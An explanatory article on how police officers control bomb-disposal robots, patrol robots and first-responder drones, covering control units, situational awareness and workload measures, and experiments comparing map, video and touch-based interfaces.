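# Human-machine interfaces for controlling police robots and autonomous systems

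## Police robots, their controls and the demands on the operator

Human-machine interfaces for police robots are the screens, hand controls and software through which officers receive sensor data from a robot and send it commands. The robots range from tracked vehicles that handle suspected bombs to drones that fly to emergency calls from a box on a roof. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari define a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it has sensed and acts on the result, a definition that covers all of these. Very few of them work without a human operator, who may stand behind a van at the edge of a cordon or sit in a control room across the city.

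An officer who enters a room can see all of it, hear where a voice comes from, smell gas and turn round, but an operator who sends in a robot has only a video picture, perhaps sound, and a few readings such as battery charge. How well the operator judges the situation therefore depends a good deal on the interface and on how much attention it takes to use.

### The machines and what their operators do

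Bomb-disposal robots run on wheels or tracks and usually carry a jointed arm. The operator controls them manually, first driving the vehicle up to the object and then working the gripper. Police also use them for other tasks, such as reaching people who have barricaded themselves in, and in Dallas in 2016 officers used one to kill a gunman with an explosive charge.

Legged robots can go where stairs and clutter would stop a wheeled vehicle. The best known is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that the New York and Los Angeles police have adopted. The operator steers it, and the onboard software places its feet. Other robots are small enough to throw through a window into a room that nobody has entered yet. The operator then drives the robot at floor level, where a sofa can fill the camera's whole view.

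Patrol robots require less steering from the operator but more monitoring. They follow a route and record video, and some models run software that reads number plates or flags people in restricted areas. The Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026) describes patrol robots with all-round cameras and another camera on an extendable mast. The force plans to put them in more Changi Airport terminals and some public transport stations from 2027.

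The main change in police drone use in recent years is where the pilot works. Traditionally, an officer drives the drone to the scene and flies it within sight. Many forces now also keep drones in weatherproof boxes, called docks, from which an operator in a control room can launch them. A programme that sends such a drone to an emergency call, often ahead of the officers, is called "drone as first responder". Chula Vista, California, started the first one in 2018, flying from the roof of its police headquarters. Operators in the city's operations centre control the drone and tell officers what they see, and the officers can watch the same video on their phones.

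### The operator control unit

Engineers call the operator's end of the system the operator control unit. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (National Research Council, 2005), a report on a workshop supported by the US Army's research laboratory, defines it as the interface an operator uses to control a remote unmanned vehicle. The Army's designs at that time ranged from a pocket computer to a 17-inch screen. Police units have a similar range, from a handheld controller with a built-in display to a desk with several monitors.

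Whatever its size, the control unit completes a loop between the officer and the robot. When an officer drives a tracked robot towards a suitcase in a railway station, a camera on the robot records the scene and a radio or cable link carries the video back. The control unit displays it, typically beside the battery level, the signal strength and a diagram of the arm. The officer judges that the suitcase is slightly to the left and pushes a stick. The unit turns that movement into a command, the link carries it to the robot, and the motors turn the tracks. The camera then records a slightly different view and the cycle repeats. A fault at one stage affects the stages that follow. If the camera misses a kerb, for example, the officer steers as if it weren't there and the robot tips over.

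The communications link between robot and operator constrains the rest of the control loop. Participants in the military workshop noted that ground robots need more detailed imagery than aircraft, because the ground is more cluttered and uncertain, and that limited bandwidth restricted how much detail could reach the operator. Radio networks have improved greatly since 2004, and the link now also determines where the operator can sit. The trade news site DroneXL (2026) reported that Singapore controls its docked police drones over the 5G network, so a central pool of operators can fly any of them from one room. The drones in the larger of its two systems carry three types of camera, a loudspeaker and a spotlight, and each needs space on an operator's screen.

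In a drone first-responder programme, the decision to send the drone, the piloting and the response to its video may fall to three people with separate displays. The Metropolitan Police's *Met launches new drone programme to keep Londoners safe* describes the sequence for an emergency call in London. The control room decides whether to send a drone, and a trained operator launches and pilots it remotely. Live video goes to the control room and to mobile users, and staff use it to decide which resources to send. The drone then returns to its box, which closes over it for charging.

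A drone's operator must also avoid other aircraft. US rules require pilots to see and avoid one another from inside their aircraft, which a drone pilot cannot do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can waive that rule for police and fire services. But *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), the FAA's questions and answers for applicants, says the duty not to endanger other aircraft remains. When a department wants to fly from a command post, the FAA's main question is how the pilot will detect and avoid other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Part of the solution has to be on the control unit, such as a receiver that plots aircraft that broadcast, or a radar, acoustic or camera system that finds the rest.

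Giving all of a force's robots the same controls would reduce the training officers need. However, the workshop report warns that if every machine looks alike on the screen, operators may forget how each one behaves, which can lead to errors. For example, a drone hovers when the pilot lets go of the sticks, whereas a tracked robot on a wet ramp may not stay where it is.

### Teleoperation, supervisory control and autonomy

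The operator's share of control varies. In teleoperation, the operator continuously drives or flies the robot from a distance. The standard police case is the bomb technician with the suitcase. Software can also assist the operator without taking over. Isaacs and colleagues give the examples of a robot that avoids a collision when its user steers it at an obstacle, and software that helps the user grip or pick up an object.

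Under supervisory control, the operator gives the robot a destination or route, watches it carry this out and steps in when needed. The police department of Campbell, in northern California, works this way. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the retired officer who created the department's drone programme describes how the drone takes off from a rooftop box and follows a pre-programmed route to the call. An officer in the department's flight room can see the drone's live video and the view from cameras on the roof. Hong Kong uses the same approach for patrols. According to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Pilot Scheme for 'Operational Deployment of Drones'*, drones based at docks fly planned paths within predefined zones while qualified pilots monitor them.

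A fully autonomous robot carries out its task without anyone steering it or approving each step. Traffic robots in the Chinese city of Hangzhou come close. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. they move between pre-set positions at road junctions, make hand signals in time with the traffic lights and warn e-bike riders who have no helmet, all without remote control, their maker told Reuters in CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Police teams still monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, and passers-by can reach the local police through them. The robots have no power to arrest. The maker says they recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy and have issued more than 170,000 warnings, but Reuters could not verify these figures. Traffic reminders suit an autonomous machine better than most police work does, partly because a polite but mistaken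 warning does little harm.

Which of these modes applies depends more on the task than on the machine. One drone may fly itself to an address under supervision and then need a pilot to steer it manually as it follows a man between parked cars. The operator is by turns a monitor, a supervisor and a controller, and the National Research Council's report notes that each role makes different demands on perception, movement and thought. In Army trials presented at the Council's workshop, experimental ground vehicles drove themselves about 88 per cent of the time, and human interventions lasted one to three minutes. Those vehicles are two decades old and were not policing crowded streets, so the percentages do not carry over to police robots. But police operators probably also spend long stretches watching, interrupted by short spells of manual control that begin just when the automation has met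 something it cannot handle.

### Situational awareness and workload

To step in well, the operator has to know what is going on, which researchers call situational awareness. Most of them follow the US engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels. At the lowest level, perception, a drone operator notices a man in a grey coat beside a fence. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that the fence borders a railway line and that the man fits the description of a missing patient. At the highest, projection, the operator foresees that the man will reach the track before the nearest patrol car reaches him. An interface can support one level but not another. For example, an operator with sharp video but no map could see the man without realising that he is next to a railway.

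*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, which deals with people who oversee self-driving cars by video, objects that Endsley's scheme explains little about how people use the information around them to build awareness. Some researchers instead describe a cycle in which expectations guide what a person looks at, and what they see corrects those expectations. Others attribute awareness to the whole system of people, vehicles and infrastructure. This last view fits a police operation fairly well, since the pilot, the dispatcher and the officers on foot each know part of the situation. For testing a control unit, though, Endsley's three levels have an advantage, because testers can write questions for each one.

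Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. Participants in the military workshop identified several things that raise it, including controlling a second robot, doing a second task at the same time, and switching between systems or modes of operation. The physical environment also affects workload. An officer holding a tablet in the rain has less spare capacity than one at a desk. Participants also said that an operator can stay fixed on one task for too long or be distracted by something vivid but irrelevant on the screen.

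In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situational awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. The participants were not pursuing anyone, so the size of the drop in a police operation remains unknown. But the finding suggests that an operator can lose track of a scene even when the video is good, because flying, using the radio and reading the map take up the attention needed to watch it.

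### Measuring awareness

The best-established test of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley also devised. While participants work through a simulated task, the experimenter freezes the simulation at certain moments, hides the displays and asks questions about it on all three levels. For example, the experimenter might ask where the second vehicle is, whether it is moving away from the suspect, and whether the battery will last until the relief drone arrives. The experimenter scores the answers against what was true in the simulation.

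*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which the researchers stopped the flight six times, for no more than five minutes each, and asked each participant 38 questions in batches of four to eight. Participants had to turn to the right to write their answers, so that they could not see the instruments. The score was the number of correct answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, such questions should be clear, cover only what matters to the operator's task, and have answers that are indisputably right or wrong.

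*Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) outlined an early way to judge supervisory interfaces for robotic vehicles by the operator's situational awareness. This was a useful shift because an operator who understands very little of a task may still complete it through luck or because the scenario is easy. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive link between awareness and task performance, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the other.

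SAGAT's main limitation for policing is that it requires freezing the task, which is impossible during an armed siege. It therefore belongs in simulators and exercises, and the experimenter must know in advance what will happen in order to prepare the questions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* reports a compromise used in a military training exercise, which paused twice a day at set times while each staff member answered an on-screen questionnaire. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the task continues. This avoids the freeze but gives an already busy person one more thing to do.

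*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that SAGAT was the most thoroughly validated technique, and that it was more sensitive and more predictive of performance than questions asked in real time. However, all the evidence for its validity came from a narrow group of reviews, which raises doubts about independence, and a critic had warned that the way those reviews selected significant results could overstate how well SAGAT predicts performance. Most of the other tools lack rigorous independent validation. A vendor's claim that a display "improves situational awareness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

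Self-ratings are much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the researcher R. M. Taylor developed, operators rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The usual formula subtracts the shortfall in attention from understanding:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator who gives understanding 6 out of 7, demand 5 and supply 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. However, people can only rate the awareness they believe they have. If this operator has been following the wrong man for ten minutes, the score is still 5, and it may be higher than that of a colleague who is following the right man but worries about losing him. SAGAT would reveal the mistake if it included a question about the man's identity. Self-ratings measure confidence, which affects what an operator tells the officers on the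 ground, but they do not show whether that confidence is justified.

### Measuring workload

For workload the standard instrument is itself a self-rating. NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that researchers at the US space agency published in the 1980s, has six scales, each from 0 to 100. After the task the operator rates all six. In the full version the operator also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale becomes its weight. The following ratings are invented, for an officer who has just driven a robot up to a suspect package:

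| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (a high rating means a poor result) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

Dividing 990 by 15 gives a workload of 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is about 53. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

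This scale has no threshold above which a police operator becomes unsafe. It is most useful for comparing two control units when the same people perform the same task with each. The score also depends on memory and does not show how demands changed during the task. Twenty quiet minutes followed by forty very demanding seconds may produce a moderate score, even though the operator needed the interface's support during those forty seconds.

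Bodily measures can fill that gap because they run continuously and need no answers from the operator. Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, but it also rises with fear, heat and physical exertion. All of these are common in police work, and heart rate alone doesn't show which one caused the rise. Eye tracking records where the operator looks and for how long. The review of remotely controlled cars mentions a study in which eye fixations predicted SAGAT scores, so gaze provides some information about awareness. Still, an operator can look at a weapon on a small, blurred picture and not recognise it. A careful evaluation would combine at least a freeze test with a workload rating, and use heart or eye data to find the moments worth examining.

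### The spread of drone programmes

It is hard to say how many officers now do this kind of work, because the best US figures count permissions. In April 2025 the FAA introduced a faster process for waivers that let public safety agencies fly drones beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly. Records published in July 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, show that over 1,000 agencies had received one by February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the seven years before the change. The recipients include fire and emergency services, but the vast majority are law enforcement agencies, according to The Appeal's *First came the Flock cameras, now local cops want autonomous drones*. The FAA's public list of these waivers had 1,600 entries by the end of November 2026, though each entry is a waiver rather than an agency.

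An agency with a waiver may not be running a programme. The FAA describes drone as first responder (DFR) as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and leaves applicants to define their own operation. The waiver lasts 48 months and comes in two main forms. About 87 per cent of applicants rely on staying low, generally at or below 200 feet or close to buildings and other obstructions, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. The other 13 per cent have electronic systems to detect other aircraft and may fly up to 400 feet. Both forms are based on one pilot per drone, as DroneXL points out, and flying several at once requires a separate review.

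There is less evidence of actual flying. Chula Vista has passed 25,000 flights. Axon, which sells first-responder drone systems and so has an interest in a large number, estimated in early 2026 that a mission begins somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, or nearly 2,900 times a day. Many of the flights are also less dramatic than the sales material suggests. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's records which found that drones often went to low-risk calls, such as loud music. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a general US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, which would also cover commercial operators, was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

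British police use drones a great deal, but mostly in the traditional way. *Transforming Policing from Above*, by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces, reports nearly 54,000 deployments in a year for police drones of every kind. First-responder drones are still on trial, in London and with forces such as Norfolk, Cleveland and West Midlands. The London trial began in October 2025 with two drones and has since grown to nine, which attend around 200 incidents a week, according to Metropolitan Police Commissioner Rowley in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*. He said the drones arrive in about two minutes, compared with an average of nine for response officers. The drones wait on roofs in a few districts, so the two averages may not describe the same calls. He wants drone cover in every London borough within a year.

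Police in Asia have put more emphasis on routine patrol. Hong Kong began automated drone patrols from docks near its border in May 2025 and extended them to the island of Cheung Chau and the Peak in January 2026. In Singapore, operators at the police command centre oversee the newest drones, which have patrolled from eight docks since May 2026. The Singapore Police Force lets one operator oversee several systems once it considers the technology mature, and keeps officers in charge of critical decisions for newer machines. In August 2026, the maker of the Hangzhou traffic robots said that nearly 50 were working in about eight Chinese cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year.

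## How an operator sees and understands a scene through a robot

Driving a robot by video is like looking through a drinking straw or a keyhole, a comparison that Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) repeat from earlier research in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*. They also note that poor situational awareness has confused operators in robot competitions and in search-and-rescue training. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites an earlier finding that for about 30 per cent of the time, people driving rescue robots did nothing else but work out what was going on, even when their task was to find victims quickly.

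Those operators were searching mock disaster sites, where nobody was hiding from them or likely to shoot at the robot. But police operators work with much the same cameras and geometry, and they make much the same mistakes.

### Why a remote view misleads

A camera with a fixed angle of view covers a width of 2 × distance × tan(half the angle). With a 60-degree view, that is about 1.2 metres at a distance of one metre and 5.8 metres at five. A person in the robot's place would see roughly 200 degrees and could turn their head at once. The operator therefore tends to miss things that are close and to one side. A robot that has just entered a bedroom may film the far wall clearly while a man stands beside the door frame, a metre from its tracks. The operator may also forget a table that left the picture several seconds earlier and swing the back of the robot into it.

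Small ground robots also have cameras close to the floor. If the lens is 20 centimetres up and a sofa 50 centimetres high stands one metre away, the line of sight over the sofa rises 30 centimetres per metre, so four metres from the robot the sofa hides everything below 1.4 metres. The operator can't see someone crouching there and may mistakenly report that the room is empty.

A drone has the opposite difficulty. From directly above, a wall looks like a line and only a person's head and shoulders are visible, so the operator can easily misjudge whether a fence will stop someone or what they are holding. Distance makes this worse. At 60 metres, close to the 200-foot ceiling that most US first-responder programmes work under, a camera with an 80-degree view covers ground about 100 metres across. Even if the picture is 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel represents 2.6 centimetres, and a phone or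 a small pistol spans six or seven of them. Zooming in tenfold gives the object ten times as many pixels across but cuts the width of visible ground to 10 metres, so the operator can identify the object but miss a second person approaching.

A single lens also loses depth. An object's size in the picture depends on its real size divided by its distance, so a 60-centimetre gap at two metres looks as wide as a 90-centimetre gap at three metres. Someone at the scene can tell them apart with two eyes and a small movement of the head. The operator must rely on shadows, familiar objects and the way the picture changes as the robot moves, and a bare stairwell has few of these clues. As a result, operators drive at openings that are too narrow for the robot, or close the gripper a few centimetres short of a bag's strap.

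Many robots can turn the camera without turning the body, which helps with the narrow view but can confuse steering. If the operator has turned the camera left to look into a side room and then pushes the stick forward, the robot moves along the corridor while the picture slides sideways. An operator who has forgotten that the camera is turned may steer to correct a drift that doesn't exist, and hit the wall. Nielsen and colleagues describe a similar problem with maps. If north is always at the top, pushing the stick forward moves the robot's icon up the screen only when the robot is heading north. To a novice, the same action seems to produce different results in what looks like the same situation.

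An operator hears and feels little through a robot. A single microphone may pick up a person's words but not the direction they come from, and the robot's motors may drown them out. The operator also cannot feel how hard the arm is pulling, and a misjudged pull near a real bomb could set it off. At a bomb squad contest covered by Popular Science (2013), teams had to open a car door with an Andros F6A robot. One team underestimated the robot's strength and broke off the handle. Another opened the door only with great effort.

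### Five kinds of awareness

Endsley's three levels describe how deeply an operator understands a situation. When Drury and colleagues studied robot operators, they found her definition too general to show what exactly an operator had failed to understand. They therefore sorted awareness by its subject into five kinds, whose initials spell LASSO. Their examples come from rescue workers who drove robots through a test arena while thinking aloud:

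- Location is where the robot is in relation to landmarks. One operator drove into a dead end and admitted that he no longer knew where he was.
- Activities are what the robot is doing and whether it is making progress. One operator drove up a pole, and when the experimenters stopped the robot he had to ask whether he had crashed it.
- Surroundings are the obstacles close to the robot. One operator couldn't turn right and could see nothing in contact with the robot, although an obstacle was in the way.
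- Status covers the robot's condition, such as its battery level or a camera that something has knocked askew, and also its current mode and what it can do in that mode. One operator insisted that the robot would fit through a hole, unaware that its "safe" mode, which stops it short of obstacles, was holding it back.
- Overall mission is how the whole task is going. One operator said that through concentrating on driving he had "lost focus on what I'm supposed to be doing", which was to find victims.

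The distinctions matter because different failures can look identical on the screen. A robot that won't move forward may have hit a chair leg below the camera's view, or its software may have stopped it a few centimetres short of a door frame. The operator needs a better view of the robot's surroundings in the first case, but a message giving the mode and the reason for the stop in the second. Drury and colleagues found that when operators could not explain why a robot wouldn't move, it was most often because they hadn't realised it was in safe mode.

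### A map or a video picture at the centre of the screen

Drury and colleagues developed the scheme to compare two existing rescue-robot systems. In the map-centred system, a three-dimensional map filled the middle of the screen, with obstacles shown as blue blocks and the robot as a red figure. The video appeared in a window that turned with the camera. The video-centred system showed a large picture from the selected camera and a smaller one from the other camera, mirrored like the view in a rear-view mirror. A panel below the large picture turned yellow when an obstacle was a foot away and red when it was within half a foot. The map was at the edge of the screen, and the operator could switch it off.

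Eight people with search-and-rescue experience, aged 25 to 60, used both systems in arenas built to a standard design for testing rescue robots. With each system, they had 25 minutes to explore about 2,000 square feet and locate as many victims as possible well enough to direct rescuers to them. The researchers then gave them a surprise task of driving back, within five minutes, to a place they had seen before. The researchers recorded 100 relevant remarks from people using the map-centred system and 92 from people using the video-centred one, checked them against video of the robot, and judged whether each remark showed good or poor awareness of each kind. The table gives the results as percentages of all remarks about each system, rounded to whole numbers.

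| Kind of awareness | Good: map-centred | Good: video-centred | Poor: map-centred | Poor: video-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Activities | 6 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Surroundings | 12 | 29 | 21 | 24 |
| Status | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Overall mission | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map-centred display was better for location and status, and the video-centred display for surroundings and activities. Only the difference in activities was statistically significant (p = 0.02). That difference is also plausible, because an operator can tell that a robot is stuck when the picture stops moving, while an icon on a map may creep so slowly that nobody notices it has stopped. The evidence for the map is much weaker. Two remarks showed good awareness of status with the map, compared with one with video. For location, the map produced 15 good remarks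 to video's 13, but also 18 poor ones to video's 13, partly because people recognised places they had visited when they saw them again on video.

The systems also differed in more than layout. The video-centred robot had lights and a rear camera, and the other robot had neither. On the map-centred screen, the blue blocks often covered the video, and when the camera turned, the picture became so slanted that people craned their necks to see it. Some operators stopped trusting the blocks after they saw the robot drive "through" them. The experiment shows most clearly that an indoor search needs both kinds of display, and that a map drawn over the video can hide what the operator is looking for. Police who search buildings by robot have a similar task, except that the person they are looking for may move after the robot has passed.

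### Placing the video inside the map

Conventional control units show the video, the map and the camera's angle in separate windows, each from a different viewpoint, so the operator has to rotate the views mentally to fit them together. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks tried to combine them in one display. The robot builds a map with a laser rangefinder, and the software turns the map into a simple three-dimensional model with raised walls. The operator sees a scale model of the robot at its correct position on the map, viewed from slightly above and behind. The live video appears on a panel in front of the model robot. When the camera turns left, the panel moves round to the left, so that a door in the video lines up with the gap in the wall on the map.

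The researchers compared this display with separate windows in six sets of experiments, some in simulation and some with real robots. The table shows most of the results, with average times in seconds.

| Task | Participants | Separate windows | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated | 32, using both | 249 s, 237 collisions in all | 212 s, 30 collisions in all |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8, using both | 553 s, 83 collisions in all | 270 s, 6 collisions in all |
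| Explore and map an unknown room, simulated | 30 for each display | 272 s, 14.9 collisions each | 178 s, 5.1 collisions each |
| Look for flags down side corridors with a movable camera, simulated | 44 for each display | 250 s, 6.0 collisions each | 157 s, 0.6 collisions each |
| Search a cave for people in six minutes, simulated | 18, using both | 18.1 places identified, 8.6 collisions each | 21.1 places identified, 4.8 collisions each |
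| Search a real building for hidden objects | 18, using both | 44.5 s to identify each object | 40.0 s to identify each object |

The times for the mapping task cover only people who finished. Many drove the simulated robot into a wall and couldn't get it out, including 17 of the 30 people who used separate windows and 9 of the 30 who used the combined display. In the route-following experiments, people also rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX when they used the combined display.

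In the corridor experiment, participants using separate windows took about as long with a movable camera (250 seconds) as with a fixed one (249 seconds). With the movable camera they drove a shorter distance, but more slowly, because they stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, and centred it again before driving on. The combined display showed which way the camera was pointing in relation to the robot, so participants generally kept driving while they looked, and the movable camera cut the average time from 181 seconds to 157.

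Another experiment tested whether operators do better with both a map and video than with only one of them. In a simulated maze, people with separate windows were fastest when they had only the map, and adding video slowed them down. When 21 people drove a real robot through the halls of a university building, video was more useful than the map, and adding the map in a separate window brought no improvement. With the combined display, adding video to the map did not hurt performance in the simulation, and with the real robot the two together worked better than either alone. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that separate windows compete for the operator's attention. For a police force choosing a control unit, this means an extra window can slow the operator down even if everything in it is correct.

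The result closest to police work, from a search of a real building, was the weakest. The two displays did not differ significantly in total search time or in the number of objects found, and the only gain was about four and a half seconds per object. The display seems to help mainly with driving, including the driving done during a search. The participants included visitors to a science museum, and trained bomb technicians might gain less because they have already learned to combine the windows in their heads. The laser also scanned only a flat plane a few inches above the floor, so its map would show a table's legs but not its top, and would show little of a staircase or a slope.

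### Touch and sound as extra channels

If the screen is crowded, a designer can send some of the information to another sense. This idea draws on psychologist Christopher Wickens's proposal that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. An operator reading a number plate, for example, can still notice a buzz on the left side of the waist.

de Barros, Lindeman and Ward (2009), in *A Multi-sensorial HRI Interface for Teleoperated Robots*, tested a vibrating belt that warned operators when the robot was close to hitting something. Four groups searched a simulated collapsed building for spheres. One group had the belt, one had a ring on the screen that gave the same warning, one had both and one had neither. Afterwards everyone sketched a map of the building, so that the researchers could judge how well they had understood it. The results suggested that touch and on-screen warnings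 may improve performance in a search, and perhaps awareness too, but the researchers put this no more strongly. They also stress that the groups must be alike to begin with. Each person used only one version, and a group that happens to contain more video-game players may do better for that reason alone.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave touch a larger role, with people who watched autonomous vehicles without steering them. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35, watched a simulated car or drone through four cameras on three large monitors. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in from different directions at 15 metres a second. They could approach the car from eight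 positions and the drone from 14 positions on three levels. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their awareness on the SART and their workload on the NASA-TLX.

Each participant did this with the screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. The vest had 40 small motors. A one-second buzz on the back gave the horizontal direction of an approaching vehicle, and in the drone scenario a buzz on the chest or abdomen showed whether the vehicle was coming from above or below. The table shows the average scores. Workload was evidently scored on a shorter scale than the usual 0 to 100.

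| Interface | Awareness, ground | Awareness, air | Workload, ground | Workload, air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Watching the drone gave significantly lower awareness and a higher workload than watching the car. Both interfaces with the vest gave significantly higher awareness than the screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly between the three interfaces. When Wang and colleagues analysed the parts of the awareness score separately, only the combination of screens and vest significantly raised participants' rating of how well they understood the situation, compared with the screens alone.

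For police who watch drones from a control room, these results are encouraging but preliminary. Wang and colleagues analysed only self-ratings, which do not show whether people located the hazards correctly. The finding about workload is also less certain than it sounds, because the experiment had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The comparison of air and ground cannot isolate the effect of flying, because the drone scenario also had 14 directions to watch instead of eight and a more complicated pattern of buzzes.

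The simulation was easier than real operation in other ways. The vest received the exact position of each hazard, so it never gave a false alarm. On a real drone, the cue would depend on a sensor that sometimes mistakes a bird for an aircraft, and operators may learn to ignore a vest that often gives false alarms. Participants also knew from the tone when to pay attention, whereas an officer on a night shift may wait hours for something to happen. And participants only had to notice that something was approaching. A vest can show an operator which way to look, but the operator still needs the picture to see whether the person there is a suspect or a child.

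Sound can also direct attention, and Wang and colleagues cite a virtual-reality driving study in which acoustic cues improved awareness in simulated accidents. But a police operator is often already listening to a commander on the radio, a colleague in the same room or, through the robot's microphone, the person officers are trying to talk to. By Wickens's reasoning, an extra alarm would compete with these sounds, so touch is the better channel for a simple warning about direction. Touch could also help operators handle objects. If the control resisted the operator's hand when the robot's gripper met resistance, a technician could feel a door handle begin to move. US bomb squads have wanted this kind of force feedback for years.

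### What the operator needs to know at each step

Choosing what to present on a screen or through a vest requires knowing which decisions the operator has to make. To find this out, researchers do a task analysis, in which they interview experienced people, watch them work, and break the job down into goals. They then identify the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. They can then consider removing anything on the screen that doesn't support a decision.

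In *Information abstraction visualization for human-robot interaction*, Humphrey (2009), at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, applied this approach to the response to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents, where bomb technicians work alongside firefighters, medical staff and commanders. He did two such analyses, then developed a way to trace how information changes as it passes between people. A technician sees wires running into a bottle, for example, while the commander needs to know how far back to move the crowd. Humphrey therefore argues that each person should have a display suited to their responsibilities. The research drew on three years of responders' comments and observations of exercises, with help from Nashville's emergency managers. It led to a warning that poorly designed robots would seriously disrupt the work of the people around them.

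The following table shows what an analysis of this kind might produce for a bomb technician who sends a robot to a suitcase in a railway station. The entries are illustrations, not findings from Nashville.

| Step | Decision | Information the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Which route to take | Map of the concourse, obstacles near the tracks, strength of the radio signal |
| Inspection | Whether the object is suspicious | Close, well-lit picture from several sides, X-ray image if available |
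| Handling | Where to grip and how hard to pull | Distance from gripper to object, position of the arm, force on the gripper |
| Withdrawal | Whether to bring the robot back now | Battery level, clear path behind the robot, position of people near the exit |

Almost nothing in the third row appears in the first. A control unit that always shows everything in the table gives the technician about a dozen things to look at, most of them irrelevant at any given moment.

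Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, examined how such needs change during a mission. They interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots in a variety of fields. They argue that the awareness an operator needs rises and falls with the difficulty of the environment, the task, and the abilities of the robot and the rest of the team, whereas many earlier researchers had assumed that an operator should ideally know everything at all times. For example, the operator of a patrol robot needs to know very little about it while it crosses an empty car park without trouble, but suddenly needs to know a great deal if a crowd forms around it.

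From sixteen interviews, Senaratne and colleagues identified five ways in which an operator's awareness can fail to match what the situation requires. The operator can lose track of something, learn of it too late, have it wrong, know only part of it, or know too much. In the last case, an operator who follows every movement of a robot that is managing well has less attention for a call coming in on another screen, and may step in unnecessarily. Senaratne and colleagues link these failures to missed, late, mistaken and unnecessary actions, and to confusion and overload. The interviews can show that such failures happen, but not how often.

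Learning too late is the easiest failure to test, because it can be measured as the time between the robot needing help and the operator realising it. A police force could arrange for a robot to get stuck without warning during an exercise, and compare this delay for two control units instead of relying on the operators' opinions. This avoids the main drawback of SAGAT, which is that the exercise has to be frozen.

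### Design rules and their conflicts

The best-supported rule is to show related information in one place and from one viewpoint. The operator should be able to see at a glance which way the robot is facing, which way the camera is pointing and how both relate to the map. On a small handheld unit with no room for a three-dimensional model, an arrow on the edge of the video can show the direction of travel, and a single button can point the camera forward again. But anything drawn over the video covers part of it, as the blue blocks did in the map-centred system, so the operator needs a quick way to remove the overlays. During an armed search, it may be safer to start with unobstructed video and let the operator add the map.

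An interface should also explain why a robot isn't doing what the operator asked. A message such as "Stopped: obstacle 10 cm ahead, safe mode on" gives the operator both the cause and the remedy, whereas a small icon that changes colour helps only those who remember what the colour means. But messages take up attention, and a robot moving through a cluttered flat could produce one every few seconds. Software can limit the number by giving the reason only when the operator has pushed the stick and the robot has failed to respond.

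More cameras reduce the blind areas around a robot, and the rear camera in Drury and colleagues' experiment reduced the number of times people backed into things. But each camera needs bandwidth and someone to watch it. Nielsen and colleagues' results suggest that the arrangement of the pictures matters as much as their number. A rear view placed where a driver would expect a mirror is easy to learn, whereas a fourth equal-sized window in a grid makes the operator search for the right one. Zooming in shows more detail but less of the surroundings. If the control unit keeps a small wide-angle picture on the screen while the main picture is zoomed in, the operator can read a label without losing sight of the corridor.

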